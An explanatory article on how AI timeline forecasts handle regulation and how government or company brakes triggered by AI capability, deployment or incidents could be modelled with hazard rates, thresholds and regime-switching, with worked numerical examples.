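# Regulatory brakes triggered by AI capability in timeline models

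## How AI timeline forecasts treat regulation

AI timeline forecasts estimate when AI will first reach a defined milestone, such as doing nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Governments can delay that date by restricting the development or release of AI systems, and AI companies can delay it by restraining themselves. A brake is any government or company policy that slows or stops frontier AI development. Brakes probably depend on how AI develops. For example, a parliament that ignored a weak chatbot may act once an AI system can break into a power grid. Forecasters could model this by making a brake more likely or stronger as AI becomes more capable, spreads more widely or causes more accidents. The forecasts below treat regulation more simply. Some leave it out, some apply a fixed percentage reduction, and some leave it implicit in an expert's overall estimate.

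### Arrival dates, capability and hazard rates

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the arrival date, when AI capability first reaches a given milestone. People usually quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that large language models drafted and researchers checked, put the median on the forecasting site Metaculus at about 2033 in early 2026. In 2020 it was about 2070. The milestone in that forecast is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, though Metaculus defines it less strictly than many others do. Medians vary widely with the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the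 median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A model of a brake that responds to AI also needs a measure of AI progress. The capability index, *c*, is 0 at the starting point and 1 at the milestone, so the arrival date is when *c* first reaches 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar scale to study AI that speeds up its own development. Burtsev sets present capability at 0, AGI at 0.5, and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1, and defines arrival as the first crossing of 0.5, which corresponds to 1 on the index defined here. The placement of AGI is illustrative, and Burtsev offers the resulting scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts.

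The other tool is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard *h* from the start to date *t* gives the accumulated hazard *H*, and the chance *S* that the event has still not happened is

$$S(t) = e^{-H(t)}, \qquad H(t) = \int_0^t h(s)\,ds.$$

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that rare shocks belong in any 20-year forecast of AI. They use the case of a once-a-century disaster, with a constant hazard of 0.01 a year. Over 20 years the cumulative hazard *H* is 0.2, and the chance of at least one such disaster is about 18%. With five independent kinds of disaster, each striking once a century, *H* rises to 1 and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

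### Leaving regulation out by a stated condition

The cleanest way for forecasters to deal with regulation is to state that they ignore it, as the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, did in August 2026. Its forecasts now describe what will happen if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government stepping in to slow it. The group admitted that it had been unclear before, because its supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. Under the new condition, Brendan Halstead, one of those forecasters, gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, arrives by January 2030, and an 80% chance that it arrives by January 2035.

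The group thinks a forecast that assumes no slowdown is more informative than one that tries to weigh every possible slowdown. There is a good case for this, because AI progress has measurable trends that a modeller can extrapolate, while politics has far fewer, and a forecast that mixes the two is hard to check. But anyone who wants the date on which an Automated Coder will actually exist has to add their own view about regulatory brakes, and the forecast doesn't show how that view should vary with the speed of progress.

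*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios for AI in 2030 that civil servants can test their plans against. It leaves out UK policy because a scenario that already included the government's response would be a poor test. It does not assign likelihoods to the scenarios, so they are not a timeline forecast.

The exclusion covers British policy only. Cooperation between countries is one of the six uncertainties that vary across the scenarios. In Augmented Growth, international standards keep most systems secure. In Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, cooperation is weak and racing pushes safety aside. That combination is plausible, but it was chosen in advance. Take-Off has no mechanism by which more alarming AI could lead governments to restrict it, which is the possibility a triggered brake would model.

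### Taking off a flat percentage

In a paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They got this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. One of them is a 70% chance that human regulation does not derail AI development.

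That headline figure dates from 2023. Sarma and colleagues document that forecasts made by several methods have since moved earlier, and the paper is now more useful as an example of its method than as a current forecast. Regulation has little effect on its estimate. Removing the 70% factor for regulation raises the product only from 0.40% to 0.57%, while the 16% probability that AI becomes cheap enough to run lowers it far more.

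Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason as though regulation were a brake triggered by AI capability. They expect the odds of regulation "to rise massively" once AGI is in sight, because people will fear for their jobs and governments for their security. They say that states, companies and the public may act as AI shows increasing capability. Their 70% estimate of avoiding derailment partly accounts for this, since it assumes that the technical steps succeed, but it is a single estimate for a late stage of development. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 30% chance of derailment is a hazard of about 0.018 a year, whether AI is stagnating or nearing the milestone. Their argument implies that the hazard should be much higher in the latter case.

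The factor for regulation also merges the chance that a brake begins with the chance that it lasts long enough to matter. For war, the paper estimates these separately, multiplying a 40% chance of a severe war by a 75% chance that such a war delays AGI past the deadline to get a 30% chance of derailment. For regulation, it offers only a single guess. Its estimated chance that regulation does not derail AGI rises to 90% when the deadline moves from 2043 to 2100. A longer period gives regulators more chances to act, so the higher figure makes sense only if most brakes end well before 2100. A flat percentage does not model a brake's release, the point at which it ends and progress resumes.

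An invented example shows how the dates go wrong. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path that would reach the milestone in 2030 or a slow path that would reach it in 2040. There is a 60% chance that a permanent brake stops AI before the milestone on the fast path and a 20% chance on the slow path, so the average chance is 40%.

| Treatment of the brake | Milestone reached by 2035 | Milestone reached by 2045 |
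|---|---|---|
| No brake | 50% | 100% |
| Flat 40% discount | 30% | 60% |
| Brake chance depends on the path | 20% | 60% |

The flat discount gives the correct long-run total but overstates the chance of early arrival by half. This error is not visible in the 2045 column.

The AI Futures Project's condition, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, removes the brake from every possible world. With the same numbers, that leaves the fast path at 50%. Among only the worlds where no brake happened to come, the fast path accounts for a third, because brakes stop fast worlds more often. A reader who later observes that no government has acted is closer to this second case, and for that reader the lack of action is mild evidence of slower progress.

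### Judgement inside a survey median

Expert surveys do not exclude regulation from their forecasts, but they do not estimate its effect separately. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The paper also analyzes 1.7 million words of written reasons to identify what drives forecasts of fast and slow progress.

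The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert sees an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047.

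The 2050 figure is often quoted without its "if". Multiplying through by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to one person.)

None of these numbers has a separate term for regulation. The Institute asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, and some presumably had governments in mind, but the median year does not show how much they allowed for regulation. Two experts could both answer 2050 for different reasons. One thinks the technical problems are hard, while the other thinks they are fairly easy but expects governments to step in when AI gets close to AGI. After a sudden jump in capability, the first expert should name an earlier year, but the second might barely change the forecast,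 or might even expect governments to step in sooner.

The Institute's definition gives regulation a second way to delay AGI. Because AGI has to be commercially available, a government that blocks a release delays the milestone even if a company already has the system running internally.

### From calendar dates to a trigger function

The panel has also forecast a regulatory brake directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. By the survival formula, the chance of no restriction falling from 75% to 50% between 2028 and 2030 implies a hazard of about 0.20 a year, and the fall from 50% to 25% between 2030 and 2034 implies about 0.17 a year. Both are much higher than the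 0.018 implied by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, at least partly because restricting one release is a much smaller step than derailing AGI.

If a timeline model used these figures unchanged, they would act as a calendar hazard, a hazard rate for the brake that depends only on the date. Every simulated future would have the same 0.20 hazard in 2029, whether AI had stalled or was a few months from the milestone. The panelists' reasons depend on more than the date. Those who expect an early restriction cite Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they read as a sign that dangerous capability has arrived. Those who expect a late one say that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release. On a separate question about catastrophe, some panelists expect warning events to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe occurs.

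A trigger function keeps that structure. It is a rule that gives the chance or strength of a brake from the state of AI at the time. In its hazard form,

$$h_B(t) = g\big(c(t),\, d(t),\, n(t)\big),$$

where $h_B$ is the hazard rate of a brake, *c* is the capability index, *d* is the deployment share (how much of the economy's work uses AI, say) and *n* is the number of harmful AI incidents so far. A model may use only one of the three. The function *g* can be a sudden step at a threshold or a gradual rise, and in the version that governs strength its output is a cut in the speed of progress. In either version the brake feeds back on its own cause. Slower progress holds down *c*, which in turn holds down the chance or strength of further braking, so the modeller has to work through each possible future step by step and cannot apply a discount at the end.

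Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how projected timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, which the analyst chooses. A trigger function goes further because the model calculates policy along with the arrival date.

The choice of input affects when the brake takes effect. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories lagged adoption by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A brake triggered by deployment could come after the milestone if developers keep their best systems in-house. One triggered by capability could take effect before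 any release, provided someone outside the company can measure what the system does.

Incidents are the least predictable input. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gives a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050 and, if one occurs, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. This implies about a 31% chance by 2035, compared with a 75% chance of a restricted release by 2034. The panel therefore seems to expect governments to act before a disaster of that size. A trigger that counted only such disasters would miss most of the restrictions the panel foresees, which smaller incidents or capability itself would have to set off.

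## The forms a trigger can take, and when each one fires

A trigger function can take several shapes, and shapes that look alike can give very different chances of a brake before the milestone. The most important difference is whether the chance builds up with time, with capability gained or with the number of incidents. Most of the mathematics comes from outside AI. Climate economists use it to model ice sheets that may collapse and sudden restrictions on fossil fuels, and statisticians use it to model recessions. The worked cases here use made-up rates to keep the arithmetic simple and are not forecasts.

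### Thresholds, known and unknown

The simplest form is a fixed threshold. The brake begins on the date $t_B$ when the capability index first reaches a set level $c^*$:

$$t_B = \min\{t : c(t) \ge c^*\}.$$

Once the modeller has chosen a path for capability, the threshold $c^*$ determines when the brake begins. If $c^*$ is 0.8 and capability climbs steadily to the milestone in five years, the brake begins at the end of year 4 in every simulation. A company's promise to halt training when a model passes a particular test works this way, provided the company keeps it.

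With governments, forecasters seldom know where the threshold lies, and the officials concerned may not know either. The modeller can then give the threshold a probability distribution. Let $F(c)$ be the probability that it lies at or below *c*, and $f(c)$ the density of that distribution. The chance that capability climbs to *c* without setting off a brake is $1 - F(c)$. Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, use the same expression for environmental disasters that begin when a stock, such as greenhouse gas in the air, passes an unknown level. In their framework the danger in the next small increase is the density divided by the chance of having come this far safely. For a brake that gives

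$$k(c) = \frac{f(c)}{1 - F(c)}.$$

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the threshold lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and thinks every level in that range equally likely. When capability is at 0.8, the next gain of 0.05 has a 25% chance of triggering the brake. If capability reaches 0.9 without triggering it, the same gain has a 50% chance, because half of the possible thresholds have been ruled out.

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) builds this kind of learning into a model of carbon taxes. The policymaker in the model assumes there is no threshold at any temperature the world has already reached, so the model has to track the highest temperature so far. Lemoine and Traeger also point out that some of the probability for the threshold's location may fall on temperatures the world never reaches, which amounts to a chance that there is no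 tipping point. The equivalent for AI is the chance that no government would act at any capability level below the milestone.

A per-step trigger is defined by a hazard $k(c)$ per unit of capability gained. Its chance of firing by the time capability reaches $c$ is $1 - \exp(-\int_0^c k(x)\,dx)$. If $k$ comes from an uncertain threshold with cumulative distribution $F$, the integral equals $-\ln(1 - F(c))$, so the chance of firing is exactly $F(c)$. Conversely, any per-step hazard defines a distribution for a hidden threshold. An uncertain threshold and a per-step trigger are therefore equivalent, and the brake begins at the same capability levels with the same probabilities under either description.

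The equivalence between a hidden threshold and a per-step hazard is useful when asking experts for numbers, since a legislator's aide may find it easier to say at what capability Congress would act than to estimate the chance that the next model prompts it to. The equivalence assumes that capability never falls, or that the hazard applies only when capability reaches a new high. It also holds for only one brake at a time. Two governments that share a hidden threshold would act at the same moment, while two independent per-step triggers could fire years apart.

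### Time spent at a level, or capability gained

A per-month trigger has a hazard $\lambda(c)$ per unit of time that depends on the current level of capability, $c$. Liski and Salanié compare such a model to a machine under pressure, whose chance of breaking down in the next moment depends only on how hard someone is pushing it now. The trigger is called "per-month" because the risk builds up over time, but the rate can also be quoted per year.

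To get the chance of firing, write $v(c)$ for the speed of progress, in units of capability per year. Capability then takes $dc/v(c)$ years to cross a small interval $dc$, and adding up the hazard over the whole climb gives

$$P_{\text{month}} = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^1 \frac{\lambda(c)}{v(c)}\,dc\right), \qquad P_{\text{step}} = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^1 k(c)\,dc\right).$$

Speed cancels out of the second formula. A per-step trigger has a hazard of $k(c)\,v(c)$ per year, so doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years it applies.

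Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) for existential catastrophes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) traces it to page 287 of the book, and the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes some earlier mentions. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time humanity is exposed to it. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligent AI, and generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The same arithmetic applies to a policy brake, although the event is then a government or company stepping in, which may be welcome.

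A model can include both kinds of hazard. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds a state term and a step term to get the hazard of an AI catastrophe. The equivalent for a brake is

$$h_B(t) = \lambda(c) + k(c)\,\frac{dc}{dt}.$$

Gan points out that slowing down adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard, and that a pause removes step hazard only while it lasts. A company that voluntarily stops at a high level of capability is therefore safe from a per-step trigger but still exposed to a per-month trigger for as long as it stays there.

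In one example, capability rises at a constant rate and reaches the milestone in 2, 5 or 10 years. The trigger can fire only in the last fifth of the climb, from 0.8 to 1.0, which takes 0.4, 1 or 2 years. In that range, the per-month trigger has a hazard of 0.5 per year, while the per-step trigger has a hazard that totals 0.5 over the whole range.

| Trigger | 2 years to milestone | 5 years | 10 years |
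|---|---|---|---|
| Per-month, 0.5 a year in the last fifth | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| Per-step, total 0.5 in the last fifth | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Calendar hazard, 0.1 a year throughout | 18% | 39% | 63% |

The per-month trigger fires in 63% of cases on the slowest path and only 18% on the fastest, because fast progress leaves less time for anyone to act. The per-step trigger fires in 39% of cases at every speed. The two triggers agree at five years only because of how their rates were chosen.

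In the last row, a calendar hazard of 0.1 a year, which ignores capability, matches the per-month trigger at all three speeds. At constant speed the last fifth of the climb takes a fifth of the time, so 0.5 a year over that stretch adds up to the same total as 0.1 a year throughout. The two differ in where progress stops. On the five-year path, about five in six of the calendar brakes begin before capability reaches 0.8, when AI is still far from the milestone, while all the per-month brakes begin after that point. This difference affects the arrival dates a great deal once brakes can end.

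Whether real brakes are per-month or per-step is an open question. Public pressure seems to need time, because committees have to hold hearings, unions have to organize, and journalists have more to write about when a system has been in use for two years than when it came out last week. That favours a per-month trigger. But some brakes are decisions about a particular new model, and a larger rise in capability means more models to review, however fast it happens. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists cited, looks more like a per-step brake.

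The form of the trigger matters, at least in climate economics. Liski and Salanié note that one study used a hazard set by the current state, another used an unknown threshold, and the two reached almost unrelated policy conclusions from the risk of a tipping point. They caution that the studies also differ in other assumptions, so the form of the trigger may explain only part of the gap.

### Putting numbers on a per-month trigger

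Nobody can observe $\lambda(c)$ directly, but climate economists have worked around a similar problem. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) starts from experts' estimates of the cumulative chance that warming triggers a tipping point, such as 50% by 2100 if warming reaches 4 degrees in that year. Its model makes the hazard depend on the current level of warming, sums it over 100 years, and solves for the rate that reproduces the experts' estimate. A 50% chance corresponds to an accumulated hazard of ln 2, or about 0.69.

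The same method would work for a brake only if the experts had a definite path of capability in mind. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a brake before the milestone at 39%, and the trigger is live in the last fifth of the climb. Then $\lambda$ is 0.5 a year if the expert was imagining a five-year climb, 1.25 for a two-year climb, and 0.25 for a ten-year climb. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates for a restricted release without attaching a capability path to them, so we can't use its answers to work out the rate or to tell the two kinds of trigger apart. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask about at least two speeds. An expert who answers 39% for both a fast and a slow climb has a per-step trigger in mind, while one who answers 18% for the fast climb and 63% for the slow one has a per-month trigger in mind.

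The closest published relative of a capability-triggered brake is probably in Barnett (2024), in *A Run on Fossil Fuel?*, a model of the economy in which a sudden shift away from fossil fuels becomes more likely as the planet warms. The shift can be a 100% carbon tax or a technology that replaces fossil fuels. Barnett's hazard is zero below a threshold temperature and rises steeply above it. With capability in place of temperature, it becomes

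$$\lambda(c) = a\left(e^{\frac{b}{2}(c - c_0)^2} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } c \ge c_0,$$

where $c_0$ is the threshold and *a* and *b* set the scale and the steepness. Just above the threshold the hazard is tiny and grows roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling the excess quadruples the hazard. A government following this rule would do little in the first months after the line and then become rapidly more likely to act.

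Barnett fits the curve to policy paths from an earlier model of climate politics by Moore and colleagues, in which the probability of strict policy rises at an increasing rate as warming and its damage grow. As direct evidence of a link between warming and policy, Barnett reports that US government spending on green research and deployment correlates at 0.72 with global temperature and 0.40 with US temperature. This evidence is weak, because any two series that rise over the same decades will correlate. AI policy has a much shorter record, and there are no comparable policy paths yet to fit a curve to.

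### When progress speeds up

The per-month trigger stops matching the calendar hazard once progress accelerates. Suppose the climb takes 18 months, 15 for the first half of the capability range and 3 for the second. This is close to the path in Gan's scenario for the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A per-month trigger with a hazard of 0.5 a year that is active only in the second half has three months in which to fire, so the accumulated hazard is 0.125 and the chance of a brake is 12%. If progress over the same 18 months were at constant speed, the second half would take nine months and the chance would be 31%. Acceleration alone therefore cuts the chance of a brake by more than half.

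A calendar hazard of 0.5 a year, applied over all 18 months, fires in 53% of cases. If a modeller wanted to represent a government that becomes alarmed late but entered 0.5 as a plain yearly rate, they would overstate the chance of a brake more than fourfold. Nearly nine in ten of those brakes would also begin in the first 15 months, before capability reached the halfway point.

A per-step trigger with a total of 0.5 in the second half still fires in 39% of cases. The fixed threshold always fires but leaves very little time. With $c^*$ at 0.8, it fires at about month 16.8, about five weeks before the milestone.

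For anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development, the choice between a per-month and a per-step trigger is one of the most important in the model. Under a per-month trigger, a brake is least likely in the worlds with the fastest progress, which is roughly the opposite of what people usually mean when they say that alarming progress will provoke regulation. A modeller can reverse this by making $\lambda$ rise steeply enough with capability to outweigh the shorter time in which the brake can fire, but that is a strong assumption about how quickly politicians react. On this path, a per-month trigger would need a rate of 2 a year in the second half to match the per-step trigger's 39% chance of firing.

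### Counting incidents

An incident trigger fires when the number of harmful incidents *n* reaches a set count *N*. The incident rate depends on how widely people use AI, so the modeller starts with a rate $\nu(t)$ that grows with deployment and adds it up into an expected count $M(t) = \int_0^t \nu(s)\,ds$. If incidents happen independently of one another, the chance that the brake has fired by date *t* is

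$$P(n(t) \ge N) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{e^{-M(t)}\,M(t)^j}{j!}.$$

The sum is the chance of having seen fewer than *N* incidents so far.

Suppose the brake takes effect at the tenth incident, there are 2 incidents a year at the start, and the incident rate doubles every year along with deployment. The expected count after *t* years is $2(2^t - 1)/\ln 2$, which reaches ten when *t* is about 2.2. If deployment didn't grow, the expected count would take five years to reach ten. The date is fairly predictable, with an 80% chance that the tenth incident falls between 1.7 and 2.6 years after the start.

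Political responses may not follow a fixed count of ten incidents, so a model could instead give each incident a one-in-ten chance of provoking a brake. The average number of incidents before the brake is still ten, but the timing becomes far less certain, with an 80% range of about 0.4 to 3.2 years. Even the first incident could trigger the brake. Real incidents probably also cluster, since one flaw in a widely used model can cause several accidents in a week, and clustering would widen the range further.

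A trigger that fires at the tenth incident contains no capability term, but its chance of firing before the milestone depends heavily on how fast capability grows. If capability climbs steadily over five years, the tenth incident almost always comes before the milestone. If the climb takes two years, that happens in about 37% of cases. On the 18-month path, the expected count at the milestone is 5.3 incidents, and the chance of reaching ten by then is about 4%. The trigger can still fire during a voluntary pause in capability, because existing systems continue to spread and cause accidents.

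Reporting also affects when an incident-count trigger fires. If only half of incidents become public, the expected date of the tenth public incident moves from 2.2 years to about 3.0, even though the systems are just as dangerous. Incident counts are still attractive to forecasters, who can look them up.

### Switching in both directions

The triggers above describe only how a brake begins. A regime-switching model also has a release rule, which describes how the brake ends. In this model, progress runs at either a free rate or a braked rate, with some chance each month of switching between them.

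Economists built models of this kind for business cycles. In Filardo (1994), in *Business-Cycle Phases and Their Transitional Dynamics*, the economy moves between expansion and contraction with probabilities that change over time. Diebold, Lee and Weinbach set out a similar method in the same year. EViews' *User’s Guide*, the manual for a statistics package, groups the two papers together as two-state models with logistic switching probabilities, which means that an S-shaped curve keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Applied to AI, with the month's starting regime in the rows and the next month's in the columns, the switching probabilities are

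$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 - p(c) & p(c) \\ r(c) & 1 - r(c) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad p(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 c)}}.$$

The first row is for free progress and the second is for braked progress, so $p(c)$ is the monthly chance that a brake begins and $r(c)$ is the monthly chance that it is released. If $\alpha_1$ is zero, $p(c)$ is constant, whatever the capability.

With $\alpha_0 = -6$ and $\alpha_1 = 4$, the monthly chance of a brake is about 0.25% at the starting point, 1.8% halfway and 12% at the milestone. At least one brake comes before the milestone in about 85% of cases on a steady five-year climb, 44% on a steady 18-month climb, and 25% on the accelerating 18-month path. As with other per-month triggers, a faster climb leaves fewer months in which a brake can start. To get per-step behaviour, a modeller has to include the month's gain in capability in the formula as well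 as the level.

This form adds a release. If the monthly chance of release, $r$, is 1 in 12, brakes last a year on average. Because capability is still high when a brake ends, the chance of another one is high too. At a capability of 0.9, the monthly chance of braking again is about 8%, so free progress at that level would last only about a year on average.

Fitting such a model to data is hard. Filardo's *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* (1998) shows that the standard method works if the variable that drives the switching is unrelated to the current regime, given the observed output. Capability violates this condition almost by definition, because a brake slows it. Using last month's capability often helps, though Filardo warns that this can fail when the output responds to a regime change with a delay.

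The difficulty arises because the statistician can't observe the regime directly in these models and has to infer it. A law or an announced pause has a public start date, so an ordinary hazard model would do. The problem would return for unannounced brakes, such as a company quietly slowing its training. Estima, which publishes econometrics software, reports that the results in Filardo's 1994 paper contain clear errors and that nobody can reproduce them from the data the author supplied. These problems don't affect the formula, but they are a reason not to borrow the paper's coefficients.

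### From trigger to enforcement

After a trigger fires, somebody still has to write an order or pass a law, and then enforce it, before anything slows down. If that takes time $\ell$, only triggers that fire at least $\ell$ before the milestone can affect it.

Evidence on how long the lag lasts is patchy. A commenter on an AI Futures Project blog post said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US corporate accounting law, passed about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. The commenter put the lag between the global financial crisis and Dodd-Frank, the US banking law that followed, at about 15 months, which is probably an underestimate. They also allowed 12 to 24 months for an agency to write detailed rules once it has the power to do so, and four to six years for the whole process. Another commenter replied that in an emergency Congress has gone from a draft to a signed law within days,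 as it did after the September 11 attacks. Neither cited a source, so eight months is best treated as an assumption, which is moderately fast by the first commenter's account but slow by the second's.

On the accelerating path, if the trigger fires at the halfway point, in month 15, enforcement begins eight months later, in month 23, which is five months after the milestone. For enforcement to begin before the milestone, the trigger has to fire by month 10, when capability has covered only about a third of the range. A government that waits for clear evidence of dangerous capability would act too late, even if it then moved as quickly as the first reader thinks Congress did after Enron.

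The lag also changes how the triggers compare at constant speed. The table uses the earlier triggers, which are live in the last fifth, and counts a brake only if it is in force before the milestone.

| Time to milestone | Per-month trigger fires | Per-month brake in force, 8-month lag | Per-step trigger fires | Per-step brake in force, 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
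| 5 years | 39% | 15% | 39% | 15% |
| 10 years | 63% | 49% | 39% | 28% |

Even the per-step trigger depends on speed if the law takes effect only after a lag. The trigger fires equally often on every path, but on the fast path the law always comes too late.

A fixed lag is a simplification. Liski and Salanié let the delay between trigger and event vary at random, so a catastrophe may already be under way without anyone knowing. If the delay before enforcement averages eight months but has the same chance of ending in any month, a trigger at the halfway point of the accelerating path leads to a working brake before the milestone in about 31% of cases, compared with none under a fixed eight-month lag. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) summarizes a related change that Crépin and Nævdal make to the standard models. In their version, which they call inertia risk, the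 hazard no longer responds instantly to a change in policy. Unlike changes in ice sheets, bills are public, so a forecaster can often see that a trigger has fired well before the brake takes effect and update the forecast then.

Preparation can shorten the lag between trigger and enforcement. If a law enacted in advance names a test and takes effect when a model passes it, there is almost no lag, and a company's own policy can work within days. A modeller should therefore set the lag separately for each type of brake.

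Developers may also change their behaviour before the brake begins, but all the formulas above take the path of capability as given until then. In Barnett's model, how fossil fuel producers respond to an expected restriction depends on its type. If they expect a technology that will make fossil fuels worthless, they extract faster, which Barnett calls a run. If they expect a heavy tax, they hold back, because lower emissions postpone it. In oil market data, Barnett finds that production rose and prices fell when restriction became more likely, as in a run, though the effect was statistically significant only for 2009 to 2019.

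A brake on AI resembles the tax more than the new technology, so Barnett's model would predict restraint. But the model assumes a single planner who bears the whole loss from triggering the tax. An AI company with several competitors bears only part of the loss from a brake and gains a lot from finishing first, so a known lag between trigger and enforcement might well encourage it to hurry.

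## What a triggered brake does to the distribution of arrival dates

A triggered brake usually changes the early part of a timeline model's distribution of arrival dates very little and the late part a lot. It also leaves many of the delayed futures stuck at capability levels just below the milestone, where the trigger is active. The rates, pause lengths and dates in the worked cases are illustrative, not forecasts.

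### Why probability collects where progress is slow

A photograph of a swinging pendulum, taken at a random moment, will most often catch it near one end of its swing, because it moves slowest there. Capability behaves the same way. The chance of finding it in a thin band of levels at a given date is the chance that it entered the band recently enough not to have left, and a slow crossing makes "recently enough" a longer stretch of time. If *v(c)* is the speed of progress at level *c*, and $q_c(t)$ is the probability density for the date on which capability passes *c*, the density of capability at date *t* is

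$$p(c,t) = \frac{q_c(t)}{v(c)}.$$

Pile-up is the probability that collects in the band just below the milestone when a brake lowers the speed of progress *v* there. Slowing progress tenfold multiplies $1/v$ by ten, but the probability density in the band rises tenfold only if enough futures have had time to reach it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks capability is equally likely to enter the last fifth of the climb at any time in the next ten years, and that crossing this band normally takes a year. At year 5, there is a 10% chance that capability is in the band. If a brake slows every crossing tenfold, that chance rises to 50%, because any trajectory that entered since year 0 is still there. That probability is all in the lower half of the band, where the density is ten times what it would be without the brake. The upper half is empty because no trajectory has had time to reach it. By year 10,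 the whole band has filled and the chance of being in it is 100%.

### The five-year climb

This example again uses the steady five-year climb with a per-month trigger of 0.5 a year, active from year 4 to year 5, the last fifth of the climb. When the trigger fires, progress stops completely. The pause lasts five years on average and has the same chance of ending each month, however long it has already lasted (an exponential distribution). Progress then resumes at its old speed, and no second brake follows.

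Let *X* be the time the trigger takes to fire once it is live and *Y* the length of the pause. The arrival date is

$$T = 5 + \mathbf{1}_{\{X<1\}}\,Y,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\{X<1\}}$ is 1 if the trigger fires before the climb ends and 0 otherwise. Engineers use the same formula for machines that break down. *Heuristic Approximations for Closed Networks* (2016) applies it to a shovel loading trucks in an open-pit mine, where a load takes its normal time plus a repair if the shovel fails partway through. Its shovel runs for 300 time units on average between failures and needs 30 for a repair. The invented brake has much longer stoppages than that, with an average wait of two years before it fires and five years before it ends.

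The trigger fires in 39% of futures. The other 61% reach the milestone at exactly year 5, so the median arrival date is year 5, the same as with no brake. The mean rises to about 7.0 and the 90th percentile to about 11.8. The chance that AI has not yet reached the milestone is 39% at year 5, 26% at year 7, 14% at year 10 and 5% at year 15.

All of that delay occurs while capability is between 0.8 and 1. On average, capability now stays in this range for about three years instead of one, so the probability of it being there, averaged over dates, is about three times as high as before.

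Pile-up also makes the exact definition of the milestone matter more. At year 5, about 20% of the probability lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and about 19% between 0.9 and 1. If the forecaster had set the milestone at 0.9, the chance of arrival by year 5 would be 80% instead of 61%. Without a brake, both milestones would be certain by then. Real milestones are seldom defined precisely enough to show which of the two a system has met. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers know afterwards that they were inside it but can't say at which step they entered. If a brake holds AI near the milestone for five years, forecasters could spend all that time disagreeing about whether it has been met.

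### A calendar hazard strands progress elsewhere

Suppose the brake stops progress completely and progress later resumes at its old speed. On the five-year path, the matching calendar hazard of 0.1 a year then gives exactly the same arrival dates as the per-month trigger, because a five-year pause delays arrival by five years wherever on the path it happens.

The two models differ in how close AI is to the milestone when it gets stuck. At year 5, the triggered brake gives a 39% chance that AI is in the last fifth before the milestone. The calendar hazard gives about 12%, with about 27% spread across the lower levels. A government planning for year 5 would therefore prepare very differently depending on which model it used.

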